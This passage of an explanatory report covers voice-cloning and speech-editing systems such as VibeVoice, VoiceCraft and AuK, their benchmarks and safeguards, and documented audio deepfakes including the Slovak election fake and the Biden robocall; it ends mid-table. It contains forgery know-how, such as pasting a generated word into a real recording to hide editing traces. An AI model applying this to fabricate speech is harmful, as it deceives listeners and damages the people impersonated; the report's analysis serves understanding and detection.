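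2. A small diffusion network starts from noise and, guided by that summary, produces one latent vector in ten steps.
3. The VAE's decoder turns the latent vector into 133 milliseconds of sound.
4. A second encoder, trained to transcribe speech, extracts the spoken content from that sound. VibeVoice adds this to the latent vector and returns both to the language model.

An ordinary language model selects its next word from a fixed vocabulary, but latent vectors are continuous, so they can't be selected from a list. The diffusion network generates each vector instead, and the σ-VAE's decoder tolerates small errors in the result.

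The low frame rate makes long conversations possible. At 7.5 vectors per second, ninety minutes of speech takes 40,500 vectors. Peng and colleagues found that speech takes about twice as many steps as its text, so the script adds roughly 20,000, and the total just fits within the language model's limit of 65,536 steps. ENCODEC's eight-codebook version produces 600 codes per second, so a model that processed them one at a time would reach the same limit with less than two minutes of audio.

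The second encoder keeps the words right when several people speak. In tests on conversations of up to 12 minutes, Peng and colleagues compared three ways of representing the speech:

| Representation | Word error rate, one speaker | Word error rate, three speakers | Word error rate, overall | Speaker similarity, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE latent vectors only | 1.06% | 13.74% | 6.22% | 0.68 |
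| One encoder trained for both sound and words | 6.79% | 1.40% | 3.55% | 0.45 |
| VAE latent vectors plus a separate content encoder | 1.93% | 2.50% | 1.84% | 0.64 |

The VAE alone was enough for one voice, but with three voices it got words wrong. Using a single encoder for both the words and the voices made the voices worse instead, because 7.5 vectors per second were too few to hold both.

Peng and colleagues trained VibeVoice on podcasts. Software divided the recordings into speaker turns, transcribed them, and discarded those with more than four speakers, which probably explains the system's limit of four speakers. The researchers chose not to clean up the sound, because noise reduction tends to distort interjections and other expressive sounds. The system can therefore reproduce breaths and lip smacks. With ten diffusion steps, it also keeps some of the voice sample's echo and background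 noise, so a clone made from a sample recorded in an echoing hall may sound as if the person were still there. Using 50 steps produces cleaner speech that matches the sample less well.

### How convincing the conversations were

For the main listening test, a language model wrote eight two-person dialogues on subjects such as technology, art and travel. They lasted between 3 and 15 minutes. Twenty-four listeners heard each dialogue from six systems, about six hours of audio per person, and rated it from 1 to 5:

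| System | Realism | Richness of expression | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sesame CSM | 2.89 | 3.03 | 2.75 |
| Higgs Audio V2 | 2.95 | 3.19 | 2.83 |
| ElevenLabs v3 alpha | 3.34 | 3.48 | 3.38 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | 3.55 | 3.78 | 3.65 |
| VibeVoice, 1.5 billion parameters | 3.59 | 3.59 | 3.44 |
| VibeVoice, 7 billion parameters | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.75 |

The larger VibeVoice came first on all three scales. Its lead over Gemini was small (0.16 points for realism) compared with the spread in each system's ratings, which was about one point either way. Gemini also used its own default voices because it could not copy the samples. The test included no real conversations, so it ranks the systems but does not measure how often listeners would have mistaken the generated conversations for real ones. On the listeners' scale, an average of 3.71 lies between "acceptable, with occasional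 unnatural elements" and "close to human speech, with minor shortcomings".

An earlier test with 20 listeners is more informative about conversations. It compared the smaller VibeVoice with CosyVoice2, which generates utterances of under 30 seconds. Peng and colleagues joined these together. Listeners rated VibeVoice higher for coherence (3.89 compared with 3.09) and for closeness to the voice samples (3.66 compared with 3.15), although the software's similarity score was higher for CosyVoice2 (0.68 compared with 0.55). Peng and colleagues suggest that the software's score mostly reflects timbre, while listeners also recognise people by rhythm and intonation.

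The headline figure of 90 minutes applies only to the smaller model. The 7-billion-parameter version, which did best with listeners, can generate about 45 minutes. Peng and colleagues skipped the last phase of its training for lack of resources. Their software tests covered conversations of up to 30 minutes. In those lasting 12 to 30 minutes, the larger model had a word error rate of 1.24% and a speaker similarity of 0.75, much the same as in shorter ones.

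Other researchers got less consistent results from the smaller model. Kim and Kim (2026), in *ZipL-Dialog*, measured word error rates of 5.0% and 13.0% on two sets of English dialogues, and on their hardware generating speech took about one and a half times as long as playing it. Peng and colleagues had measured a word error rate of 1.2% on their own short podcasts, with generation slightly faster than real time.

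According to Peng and colleagues, VibeVoice supports only English and Chinese, does not generate music or background sounds on request, and does not model overlapping speech. In real conversations, people interrupt each other and murmur agreement while someone else is speaking. A faked quarrel in which everyone waits their turn might therefore sound odd, though a faked interview or podcast would not.

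### From a faked sentence to a faked conversation

Suppose a forger has cloned the politician's voice to say "I never expected to win, so we changed the count". Listeners who hear only that sentence may ask who the politician was talking to and what came before. The forger can supply answers by generating a whole conversation in which an aide asks about the count, the politician hesitates and then explains, and the aide reacts with alarm. Listeners get a setting and a motive, and the second voice seems to confirm that the exchange took place. The aide's voice could be cloned from a real person or be one that nobody can identify.

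To fake the 1983 conversation between Thatcher and Reagan, forgers had to find suitable phrases in old interviews. More recently, a forger could have cloned each line separately and joined the results, but the conversation would have been less coherent, as listeners noticed with CosyVoice2's dialogues. VibeVoice needs only a sample of each voice and a script. A language model can write the script, as one did for the listening test, so most of the forger's remaining work is making the story believable.

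Length also creates risks for the forger. A 20-minute conversation contains far more checkable names, dates and events than a single sentence, and more chances for a mispronounced word or an implausible reaction. But a forger can publish a short extract, or regenerate the conversation until it has no obvious faults.

### Microsoft's withdrawal of the code

Microsoft released VibeVoice's text-to-speech code on 25 August 2025 and removed it on 5 September. It explained on Peng and colleagues' GitHub page that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not describe those uses. In an earlier version of the notice, preserved in a copy of the page, Microsoft said it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", a condition that is missing from the current notice.

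Jinstudio's *VibeVoice 1.5B*, a re-upload of the smaller model, reproduces Microsoft's model card. The card limits the model to research and rules out impersonating people without their explicit, recorded consent, presenting generated audio as genuine, and changing voices live during calls. It also lists three safeguards:

- an audible disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", in every generated file
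- an inaudible watermark with which others can verify that the audio came from VibeVoice
- logs of requests, stored in hashed (scrambled) form, which Microsoft uses to look for patterns of abuse

Logging works only when requests pass through a monitored server, so Microsoft can't log requests from a person who runs the model on their own computer. A disclaimer warns listeners only while it remains in the recording, and listeners need software to check for a watermark.

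VibeVoice remained available after Microsoft removed its code. AEmotion Studio, which hosts a mirror of the models, reports that somebody uploaded a copy of the larger model on 4 September, the day before Microsoft's notice, and that a community project restored the missing code. The original licence permits such copies. AEmotion Studio also says that all three safeguards are part of the released weights. That cannot be true of the logging, since a file of weights does not record requests.

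Microsoft withdrew the larger model but still offered the smaller one's weights on its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page about a year after the release. Microsoft's VibeVoice collection on the same site showed about 35,000 downloads of the smaller model.

Microsoft was more cautious with its next speech generator, a smaller real-time model released in December 2025. It supplied the voices in a precomputed form to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked users who wanted other voices to contact the team. AEmotion Studio notes that Microsoft did not publish the encoder needed to add voices. Without the encoder, users have no straightforward way to turn a stranger's recording into the latent vectors the generator expects, so a developer can limit cloning by withholding the encoder half of the VAE.

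### Cloning without a VAE

Much of what makes these systems good at cloning does not depend on a VAE. Voicebox and F5-TTS use masked-span training on spectrograms, while VALL-E predicts the discrete codes of a neural codec. CosyVoice2 combines both approaches. As *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026) explains, a language model continues the discrete codes of the voice sample, a flow-matching network then extends the sample's spectrogram to match the new codes, and a vocoder produces the sound. CosyVoice2's codes come from an encoder trained to recognise speech, not to reconstruct it, so the flow-matching network has to take much of the voice from the sample's spectrogram.

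The Seed benchmark allows a rough comparison. The error rates count characters in Chinese and words in English:

| System | What the generator produces | Similarity, Chinese | Similarity, English | Errors, Chinese | Errors, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-AudioDiT, 3.5 billion | VAE latent vectors | 0.818 | 0.786 | 1.09% | 1.50% |
| VibeVoice, 1.5 billion | σ-VAE latent vectors | 0.744 | 0.689 | 1.16% | 3.04% |
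| MaskGCT | Discrete codes | 0.774 | 0.714 | 2.27% | 2.62% |
| CosyVoice2 | Discrete codes, then a spectrogram | 0.748 | 0.652 | 1.45% | 2.57% |
| F5-TTS | A spectrogram | 0.741 | 0.647 | 1.56% | 1.83% |

LongCat-AudioDiT leads in every column, but VibeVoice, which also has a VAE, copied voices less closely than MaskGCT, which has none. The systems differ in size, training data and purpose, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the VAE.

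Kim and Kim came closer to isolating it by training the same kind of generator on the latent vectors of a VAE and on those of a plain autoencoder, both of which shortened spectrograms to a quarter of their length. The plain autoencoder gave a word error rate of 3.6%, compared with 6.5% for the VAE, and its speech scored slightly higher for naturalness. The VAE kept the voice a little better, with a similarity of 0.518 compared with 0.489. They think the KL term smoothed away details that distinguish speech sounds. This need not happen with every VAE. LongCat-AudioDiT uses a larger VAE that had adversarial training, and its speech is highly intelligible at less than half their frame rate.

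The plain autoencoder still provided the main benefit of compression, which is lower memory use. Kim and Kim's system, ZipL-Dialog, needed at most 3.2 gigabytes of memory for dialogues of up to three minutes, while a similar system working on full spectrograms needed 36. The full-spectrogram system had a lower word error rate, 4.2% compared with 5.2%, and matched the target voices somewhat more closely.

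Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CTRLSPEECH*, measured where the target's identity comes from. Their system, CtrlSpeech, generates VAE latent vectors in groups of four, each covering a tenth of a second. They kept the VAE the same and changed only what the generator knew about the speaker:

| Information about the speaker | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Speaker embedding | 0.48 |
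| Voice sample | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Without information about the speaker, the system produced clear speech in a voice unrelated to the target's. The VAE can represent the target's voice, but the generator needs an input that specifies which voice to produce.

CtrlSpeech also lets a user set the pitch, loudness and length of each speech sound. Its pitch typically differed from a real recording's by 38 hertz when it was given that recording's pitch and loudness, and by 68 hertz when it had only the text. Someone could use these controls to move the stress from "won" to "I" while keeping the cloned voice.

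Newer models differ in whether they use speech latents. *ImageTTS* (October 2026) adapts an image-generation network to clone voices by filling in missing speech latents, with separate settings for how closely the result follows the text and the voice sample. *BareWave* (June 2026) applies flow matching directly to waveforms and achieves strong zero-shot cloning without a VAE, a spectrogram or a vocoder.

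## Altering a few words of a real recording

Suppose the politician did win, and said on stage, "I won the election." A forger can turn this into a confession by replacing one word, "won", with "stole". The example comes from *Partially Edited Audio* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such edits and defences against them. The survey defines partial edits to include changes to words and changes to a single attribute, such as emotion. The altered stretch can be a single speech sound or a long passage of conversation.

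A forger who clones a whole sentence has to make the voice, the room and the occasion convincing, but a real recording already supplies nearly all of that. The speech took place, the echo belongs to the hall, and a journalist who checks the date and venue will find them correct. The survey predicts that partial edits will be less noticeable than full fakes and harder to detect, though it bases this on the nature of the edits and not on a listening test. Editing does carry one risk that a full fake avoids, because the original exists and somebody else may have a copy.

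### Splicing and infilling

The oldest method is to copy "stole" from another speech and paste it over "won". Every sound is real, so the traces are at the joins. The waveform may jump, the echo of one word may stop too early, or the background noise may change. Many recordings also contain a faint hum from the electricity supply. The hum's frequency drifts slightly over time, and a cut can interrupt that drift.

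With speech synthesis, a forger no longer needs to find "stole" in an old recording and can generate the word instead. Splicing it in leaves the same traces at the joins as splicing in a recorded word, and the word itself may contain traces of synthesis. The word may also fit the surrounding speech badly, because the generator had no access to that speech. *VoiceCraft* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the unnatural sound of earlier editors, including VoCo, to this.

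Infilling gives the generator the new transcript and the audio on both sides of the gap, so "stole" can begin at the pitch where "I" ended and lead smoothly into "the". As a result, the joins mostly no longer reveal the edit. Like LongCat-AudioDiT, the generator learns to do this by filling in hidden stretches of real speech.

Meta's Voicebox (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) fills the gap by flow matching on mel spectrograms. The software aligns the transcript with the recording, which it divides into 100 frames per second. It keeps the lengths of the unchanged sounds, and a separate network sets the lengths of the new ones. If "won" took 30 frames and "stole" needs 40, the software leaves 40 blank frames between "I" and "the". The flow-matching network fills them, and a vocoder turns the complete spectrogram into sound. Earlier infilling systems were mostly built on the assumption that a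 gap has one correct filling, which is realistic only for very short gaps, and they could typically fill no more than a second. Voicebox samples from many possible fillings and is not limited to one-second gaps.

Le and colleagues tested Voicebox on a task similar to word replacement, regenerating speech that a noise had covered. Peng and colleagues point out that Le's team showed replaced words only in online demonstrations, so Voicebox has no published scores for word replacement.

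Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) presented audio editing as one of the system's main uses. Meta kept the model and code private "because of the potential risks of misuse", according to a statement quoted by The Independent, which noted that the company named no specific harms. But Meta published the method in detail, and withholding the model did not stop others from using the technique. F5-TTS trains in much the same way, and other developers have since used it to replace words in recordings.

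### VoiceCraft and SSR-Speech

VoiceCraft represents speech as discrete codes from a neural codec, with 50 sets of codes per second. A language model that predicts codes from left to right would normally have to generate "stole" before it processed "the election". VoiceCraft instead puts a marker where "won" was, moves the gap to the end of the sequence, and generates the codes for "stole" after processing everything else. It then moves the new codes back into place and decodes the whole sequence into audio.

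People start shaping their mouths for the next sound before they finish the last one, so the end of "I" differs slightly before "won" and before "stole". VoiceCraft therefore also regenerates 0.05 to 0.14 seconds of speech on each side of the edited words, which could include almost all of a quickly spoken "the".

VoiceCraft sometimes gets stuck repeating codes, which produces long silences or drawn-out sounds. To avoid these, it makes each edit ten times with different margins, discards the four longest results and picks one of the others at random.

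Peng and colleagues tested it on 310 clips from audiobooks, YouTube videos and podcasts, many with background noise or music. Listeners compared each edited clip with the original and chose the one that sounded more natural:

| Edits | Edited clip preferred | No preference | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40.3% | 16.2% | 43.6% |
| One or two words | 39.7% | 19.4% | 41.0% |
| Two separate places | 40.0% | 13.0% | 47.0% |

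The edits evidently did little harm to naturalness, even when long. But these listeners did not have to find an altered word, as VoCo's listeners did in the test by Jin and colleagues, so the percentages do not measure how often the edits would fool a suspicious listener.

*SSR-Speech* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds on VoiceCraft and makes it more stable. At regular intervals, the system applies classifier-free guidance, as LongCat-AudioDiT does, but with random text as the comparison. This largely stops the loops, so it needs one attempt instead of ten. Twenty listeners rated a sample of its edits 4.12 out of 5 for naturalness and real recordings 4.14, a difference well within the margin of error. The system also watermarks the parts it generates.

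Peng and colleagues released the code and weights for VoiceCraft, as did Wang and colleagues for SSR-Speech. The VoiceCraft paper acknowledges that the system could be used for impersonation and fraud, but argues that open release helps researchers develop countermeasures. Nine months before the VoiceCraft paper, Meta had faced the same risk and decided not to release its code and weights.

### Replacing a word in a VAE's latent space

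A VAE allows the same kind of edit with continuous latent vectors instead of codes. Take a VAE that produces 50 vectors per second, and a recording of "I won the election" that lasts 1.8 seconds:

| | "I" | "won" or "stole" | "the election" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors in the original | 1–15 | 16–30 | 31–90 |
| Vectors after the edit | 1–15, unchanged | 16–35, new | 36–95, copied from 31–90 |

The encoder turns the recording into 90 vectors, and the software removes the 15 for "won". As in the cloning systems, the generator is a second network. Here it uses the text and the vectors on either side of the gap to produce 20 vectors for "stole". The decoder then turns the resulting 95 vectors into 1.9 seconds of sound.

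*AuK Technical Report* (2026) describes a singing synthesiser that masks only the latent vectors of the lyrics to be changed, then fills the gap using the new lyrics and the original melody. AuK's developers used it to create training examples.

Editors that follow written instructions generate the entire output. In *Ming-UniAudio* (2025), from Ant Group's Inclusion AI, the user types a request such as "substitute the word 'won' with 'stole'" and doesn't have to mark where the word occurs. A language model writes the new sentence with a marker at the edit, then produces VAE latent vectors for the whole sentence. In training, errors in the edited part count for more because the model can largely copy the rest from the source.

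AuK, released in September 2026, is also a VAE-based editor. Its flow-matching network takes the instruction and the source's latent vectors as input and generates a complete new set of vectors from noise. Before generation, AuK sets the new recording's length by scaling the source's length in proportion to the lengths of the two texts. Changing "I won the election" (18 characters) to "I stole the election" (20 characters) therefore turns a 1.8-second recording into a 2.0-second one. *UNISON* (2026) describes a similar editor for speech and other sounds, which also takes the source's latent vectors as input.

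Ming-UniAudio's developers built a test from 896 Chinese and 655 English clips, with instructions to delete, insert or replace words. AuK's developers later used the same test. These are averages over the three kinds of edit:

| | Ming-UniAudio, Chinese | AuK, Chinese | Ming-UniAudio, English | AuK, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within the edited part | 79.6% | 91.5% | 71.0% | 85.3% |
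| Word error rate | 10.5% | 3.1% | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| Word error rate outside the edit | 8.8% | 3.1% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| Speaker similarity | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

AuK did better than Ming-UniAudio on every measure. Ming-UniAudio did worst on deletions, with word error rates of 22.9% in Chinese and 27.6% in English. For replacements, such as changing "won" to "stole", its accuracy was 76.6% in Chinese and 65.6% in English.

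The English error rates outside the edit are hard to interpret. AuK's error rate is 16% on the unedited words but only 4% on all words. Most words in a clip are unedited, so the two rates presumably count errors differently. The English rates are more useful for ranking the systems than for estimating how many words changed. In Chinese the two rates are close together, and some of the remaining errors probably come from the speech recogniser.

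### Changes to words nobody edited

Even when an editor leaves the latent vectors for "the election" unchanged, the decoder rebuilds the sound from them, and it was trained only to approximate recordings. The approximation can be very good. PESQ is a program that compares a processed recording with its original, and an exact copy scores about 4.5 or slightly more. Ming-UniAudio's VAE scored 4.21 on Chinese speech and 4.04 on English, and AuK's scored 4.14 on a test set containing both languages. The decoder preserves the words and the voice but produces an entirely new waveform. Decoders also use neighbouring vectors, so the beginning of "the" may depend slightly on whether "won" or "stole" came before it.

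Codec editors have the same side effect, and so does Voicebox, because its vocoder rebuilds the waveform for the whole clip. SSR-Speech reduces the damage by also giving its decoder the original waveform with the edited part silenced.

A forger can avoid most of the side effect by cutting the new word out of the decoded clip and pasting it into the original recording. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *PartialEdit*, measured the difference. They had a language model change about one word per sentence in recordings of 108 speakers, for example turning "Please call Stella" into "Please ignore Stella", and made the changes with four editors. Two of these were versions of Audiobox, Meta's successor to Voicebox. A program then estimated how natural the results would sound to listeners, on a scale from 1 to 5:

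| Editor | Whole clip decoded | New word pasted into the original |
|---|---|---|
| VoiceCraft | 3.60 | 3.80 |
| SSR-Speech | 3.71 | 3.83 |
| Audiobox-Speech | 3.53 | 3.90 |
| Audiobox | 3.54 | 3.90 |

The original recordings scored 3.88. With pasting, every editor scored close to that, so the joins reduced quality less than running the whole clip through a codec did. SSR-Speech lost the least from full decoding, which is consistent with the original waveform helping its decoder. However, the differences are modest compared with the typical variation of about 0.3 within each group, and software estimated the scores.

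Pasting also limits the codec's traces to the new word, whereas decoding the whole clip leaves them throughout. But pasting creates joins, which are harder to hear than those in older tape splices because the generator made the word to fit the gap.

### Changing the tone and keeping the words

Some edits change how a recording sounds but not its words. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the example of "I'm fine", which an editor could make sound sad or threatening. An edited voicemail could make the caller sound more distressed than they were, and different background noise could make a call seem to come from somewhere else. An editor could also move the stress in "I won the election" from one word to another.

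Edits to prosody and emotion are much less reliable than edits to words. On SpeechEditBench, a test of several kinds of speech editing, AuK succeeded in 91.8% of edits to words, 71.3% of edits to prosody and only 9.9% of edits to emotion. Ming-UniAudio's rates were 76.5%, 26.5% and 3.4%. This may be partly because there are few recordings to train on in which one person repeats a sentence and only the emotion changes. AuK's developers therefore synthesised theirs. One system read the sentence with the desired emotion, and another imitated that emotion in the original speaker's voice.

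A forger who wants a different tone can use an actor and voice conversion instead, but the result is entirely fake and lacks the advantages of a real recording.

### What counts as fake

The tools that can make a politician appear to say "stole" also have ordinary uses. A podcaster who misreads a guest's name can correct it without recording the passage again. Le and colleagues designed Voicebox's editing to fix misspoken words and speech interrupted by noise, and Peng and colleagues expect VoiceCraft to save teachers and video producers from repeating a take because of one small mistake.

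Full decoding makes it hard to say which part of an edited recording is fake. In the decoded version of "I stole the election", software produced the sound of all four words, although the politician did say three of them. *PartialEdit* argues that only the part with changed content should count as fake, because it assumes a detector's purpose is to find malicious changes. But a forensic examiner who needs to know which parts still contain the signal from the microphone would have to mark the whole clip as altered.

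Both rules sometimes give the wrong answer. Under the first rule, if an editor makes "I'm fine" sound threatening, nothing in the recording is fake, because all the words are the speaker's own. Under the second rule, an honest podcast is altered throughout if the producer ran it through a codec to fix one word. If a forger cuts "I never said I won the election" down to "I won the election", the result is unaltered under the second rule, because every remaining sound is original.

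The survey distinguishes whether somebody edited a recording from whether the edit makes it fake or harmful. The second question depends on whether the editor disclosed the change, whether the people affected consented, and what the listener was relying on the recording to show. Zhang and colleagues contrast a podcast in which the intonation was openly corrected with a fraudulent call in which the speaker's identity was secretly altered. If a producer repairs a slurred word in a politician's interview with the politician's agreement, the edit does not harm podcast listeners. The same file is misleading if someone later offers it as evidence that the politician was sober that evening.

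A detector analyzes only the waveform, which contains no record of disclosure or consent. At best, it can show that a recording was changed and where. People still have to find out who knew about the change and who was relying on the recording.

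## Documented fabrications and how well listeners spot them

The people who exposed the best-documented voice fakes relied mostly on evidence from outside the audio, such as emails, phone records and statements from the people impersonated. Investigators have named the software in only one of the main cases, the 2024 Biden robocall, and no source attributes any of the fakes to a VAE.

### A forged conversation before the Slovak election

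On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a video began to spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, who wrote for the newspaper Denník N, seemed to discuss manipulating the vote. The conversation was fabricated. The video showed a still picture of the two of them, with subtitles and poor sound.

Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed how the video travelled that day:

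| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| After 10 a.m. | Somebody creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 12:05 p.m. | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwards it to his Telegram channel |
| About 3 p.m. | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on two Facebook accounts |
| 3:45 p.m. | Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP start examining it |
| About 4 p.m. | Slovak police warn the public about fake recordings |
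| Shortly before 10 p.m. | AFP reports that the conversation is not authentic |

The video had more than 100,000 views, about 50,000 of them through Marček's posts. Facebook labelled it false the same day, but Marček still had it on his profile weeks later. Harabin had forwarded it from a private account, and nobody could trace it further back.

The camps of both supposed speakers immediately denied that the conversation had taken place. AFP's fact-checker, Robert Barca, knew of no affordable and reliable detector for generated audio, so he consulted experts and pointed out passages with unnatural intonation. The tool used to make the audio remains unknown. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst who also judged the video inauthentic, could not tell whether somebody had used AI to dub an existing recording or had trained a model to generate the sound.

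Robert Fico's party, Smer, won the election, and several commentators credited the fake. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) claimed that it "swung" the result. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that it played a key role by galvanising disenchanted voters, but calls its analysis speculative because data were lacking.

Part of the case for a large effect is that Šimečka led in the exit polls and then lost. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, reply that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. A simpler objection is that exit polls question people who have already voted, so a gap between the poll and the count cannot show that a recording changed anyone's mind beforehand.

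The size of Smer's lead is another reason for doubt. Smer won by nearly 150,000 votes, so the fake would have had to move about 74,000 people from Šimečka's party to Fico's to account for the whole margin. That is more than half of the known views, even if each view came from a different person. But the fake also spread through private messages and chain emails to an uncounted audience, and it could have kept some people at home without changing the winner.

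De Nadal and Jančárik put more weight on what Slovaks already believed. Only 18% trusted their government before the election, and more than half accepted false stories about election manipulation. Such voters were ready to believe the recording, but many of them probably weren't going to vote for Šimečka anyway. De Nadal and Jančárik still don't rule out harm, since messaging apps hide how far a recording travels and well-known politicians gave this one an audience.

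### The Pikesville principal

In January 2024, people in and around Baltimore heard what sounded like a secret recording of Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School. A man's voice complained to someone called Kathy about "ungrateful Black kids" and Jewish parents, and said that certain Black teachers should never have been hired. Many listeners assumed that Kathy was the vice principal, Kathy Albert, who told police that she had never had the conversation.

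Three employees received the recording by email at about 10 p.m. on 16 January, according to the police charging document cited in Price (2024), *Pikesville High athletic director used AI to fake racist recording of principal*. One of them, a teacher whom the voice had singled out for criticism, sent it to several media outlets and to a student, who spread it through the school and online. Within hours, one version was approaching two million views, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*.

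The district put Eiswert on leave, and police guarded his house because of threats. His union representative immediately said the clip was probably AI, and a local reporter published the denial, but readers took it for an excuse. The BBC's reporter noticed a monotonous voice and clear edits between sentences, though these are easier to notice when you already know a clip is fake. The school jargon and staff names in the clip made it sound like the work of an insider, and according to the police, it was.

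Detectives traced the recording's source through the email rather than the audio. Subpoenas to Google, AT&T and T-Mobile led them to an internet address registered to the grandmother of Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, and to a recovery phone number registered to Darien. Eiswert had been investigating him over a payment of school money to his roommate. Darien was also one of the three people who had received the email.

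Two forensic opinions supported the police's case. One analyst found traces of AI-generated content that a person had edited afterwards, for instance by adding background noise for realism. Another concluded that somebody had joined several recordings together. These findings suggest that somebody assembled generated speech by hand. School records showed that Darien had used OpenAI tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat on three days, including the day before the recording came out, but this does not establish that either produced the voice. GZERO Media's *Alleged AI crime rocks Maryland high school* reported that the tool was unclear.

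In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant acknowledges the strength of the evidence without admitting guilt. He was sentenced to four months in jail for disrupting school operations, Newsday reported. Maryland's legislature considered a ban on using AI to impersonate people that year but did not pass it. Eiswert, who now runs another school, sued the school district and Darien. The Banner reported that they had settled on undisclosed terms.

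### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's January 2024 presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The call told them to "save your vote for the November election", implying that they couldn't vote in both. It also included "malarkey", one of Biden's favourite words.

Investigators know more about how this fake was made than about any of the others. According to the US Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on a Saturday morning. By 10:13 Kramer had two finished versions of the audio, for which his father paid $150. The acquaintance had used software from ElevenLabs, a company that sells speech generation online, and the security firm Pindrop also identified ElevenLabs software from the recording. Neither finding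 shows what kind of network the software used. According to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*, the acquaintance, a magician named Paul Carpenter, said that the recordings took about 20 minutes and that he thought Biden's campaign had approved them.

Kramer paired the cloned voice with a false caller ID. People are more likely to answer a local call, so he chose the number of a former state Democratic Party chair who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, a calling company had placed 9,581 calls.

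The former chair complained to the state's attorney general the next morning, and the White House confirmed that the recording was fake. An industry group then traced the calls through a series of phone companies to Kramer. No one knows how many recipients believed the message or stayed at home because of it.

Kramer said that he had wanted to warn people about AI. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The defence had argued that the message never mentioned Biden's name, that Biden was not a declared candidate, and that the national party had not sanctioned the primary (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). In a civil case, however, a court found that Kramer had broken the Voting Rights Act and three other laws. It awarded damages to three voters and permanently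 barred him from such robocalls, according to the League of Women Voters, which brought the case.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, which he has said he will not pay. The fine was for falsifying the caller ID, an offence that does not depend on what a caller says or in whose voice. Darien was convicted of disrupting a school. In both cases, prosecutors and regulators had to use laws that predate voice cloning.

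### Messages from impersonated officials

A forger can also send fake speech privately to the person they want to deceive. In May 2025 the FBI warned, in *Senior US Officials Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, that since April someone had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior officials. Many of the targets were current or former officials. The sender first built rapport and then tried to get into the target's accounts, for example with a link that supposedly moved the conversation to another messaging app. The FBI did not say which software generated the voices.

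Two months later, The Washington Post reported on a State Department cable about an impostor who had posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voice messages for at least two of them.

The content of a call can expose an impostor whose voice and face seem right. Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, once took a live video call from someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, a Ukrainian diplomat he knew. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) report in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* that suspicion arose only when the caller began asking politically charged questions about American elections and foreign policy. The impostor might have gone undetected for longer by keeping to ordinary diplomatic business, unless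 someone had called Kuleba back on a known number.

### A disputed clip of the mayor of Los Angeles

On 3 December 2026 a 23-second clip appeared on VeniceIntel, a social media page about crime and fraud in California. In it, a voice like Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass's says that the city can do without "a few gardeners and cooks" because new illegal immigrants will replace them. MyNewsLA's *Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026) reported that John Alle, the founder of a local campaign group, had shared the clip, claiming that several AI tools had verified it.

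The next day Bass said that the clip was an AI-generated fake. Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026) reproduced part of her statement, which gave no technical evidence. As of 5 December, no independent analysis had appeared and nobody had named a tool that might have produced the clip.

Neither side's claim settles the matter. Alle's is weak evidence without the names of the tools and their results, since a detector that works well on one kind of fake can miss another. Bass would know whether she said the words, but a politician who had said them would have a motive to deny it. The clip starts in the middle of a thought, which is equally consistent with an excerpt from a real conversation and a forgery made to look like one. A longer recording, or a witness to the supposed conversation, would be better evidence than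 either statement.

The campaign of Nithya Raman, who was running for mayor of the city, had already filed ethics complaints in October against a political action committee over an AI-generated voice that impersonated her (Seedorff, 2026, *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints*).

### Altered recordings in court

In all of these cases, the alleged fake was a new statement, but a British custody dispute that became public in 2020 involved an edited recording of a real phone call. The father's lawyer, Byron James, told The National that the mother had submitted the recording, in which the father seemed to threaten her. James obtained the original file and found that somebody had added words the father had not used. He said the mother had used software and online tutorials, but he did not identify the program.

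What is known about the case comes from one side's lawyer, since family courts in England usually sit in private and publish few judgments. If his account is accurate, comparing the recording with the original file exposed the edit.

Courts have also received wholly synthetic evidence. In September 2025 a California judge, Victoria Kolakowski, dismissed a housing case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video as a witness's real testimony. Published cases are a poor guide to how often people submit altered recordings, because undetected edits lead to no ruling on forgery and settled disputes may leave no public record.

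### Which harms get reported

Sharma and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to collect such cases. They searched four sources, two databases of AI incidents and two US government collections of fraud and crime reports, for words such as "voice" together with words such as "clone" or "deepfake". This gave them 734 incidents. They read each one and kept 569 that involved voice generation and an identifiable harm or victim:

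| People affected | Incidents |
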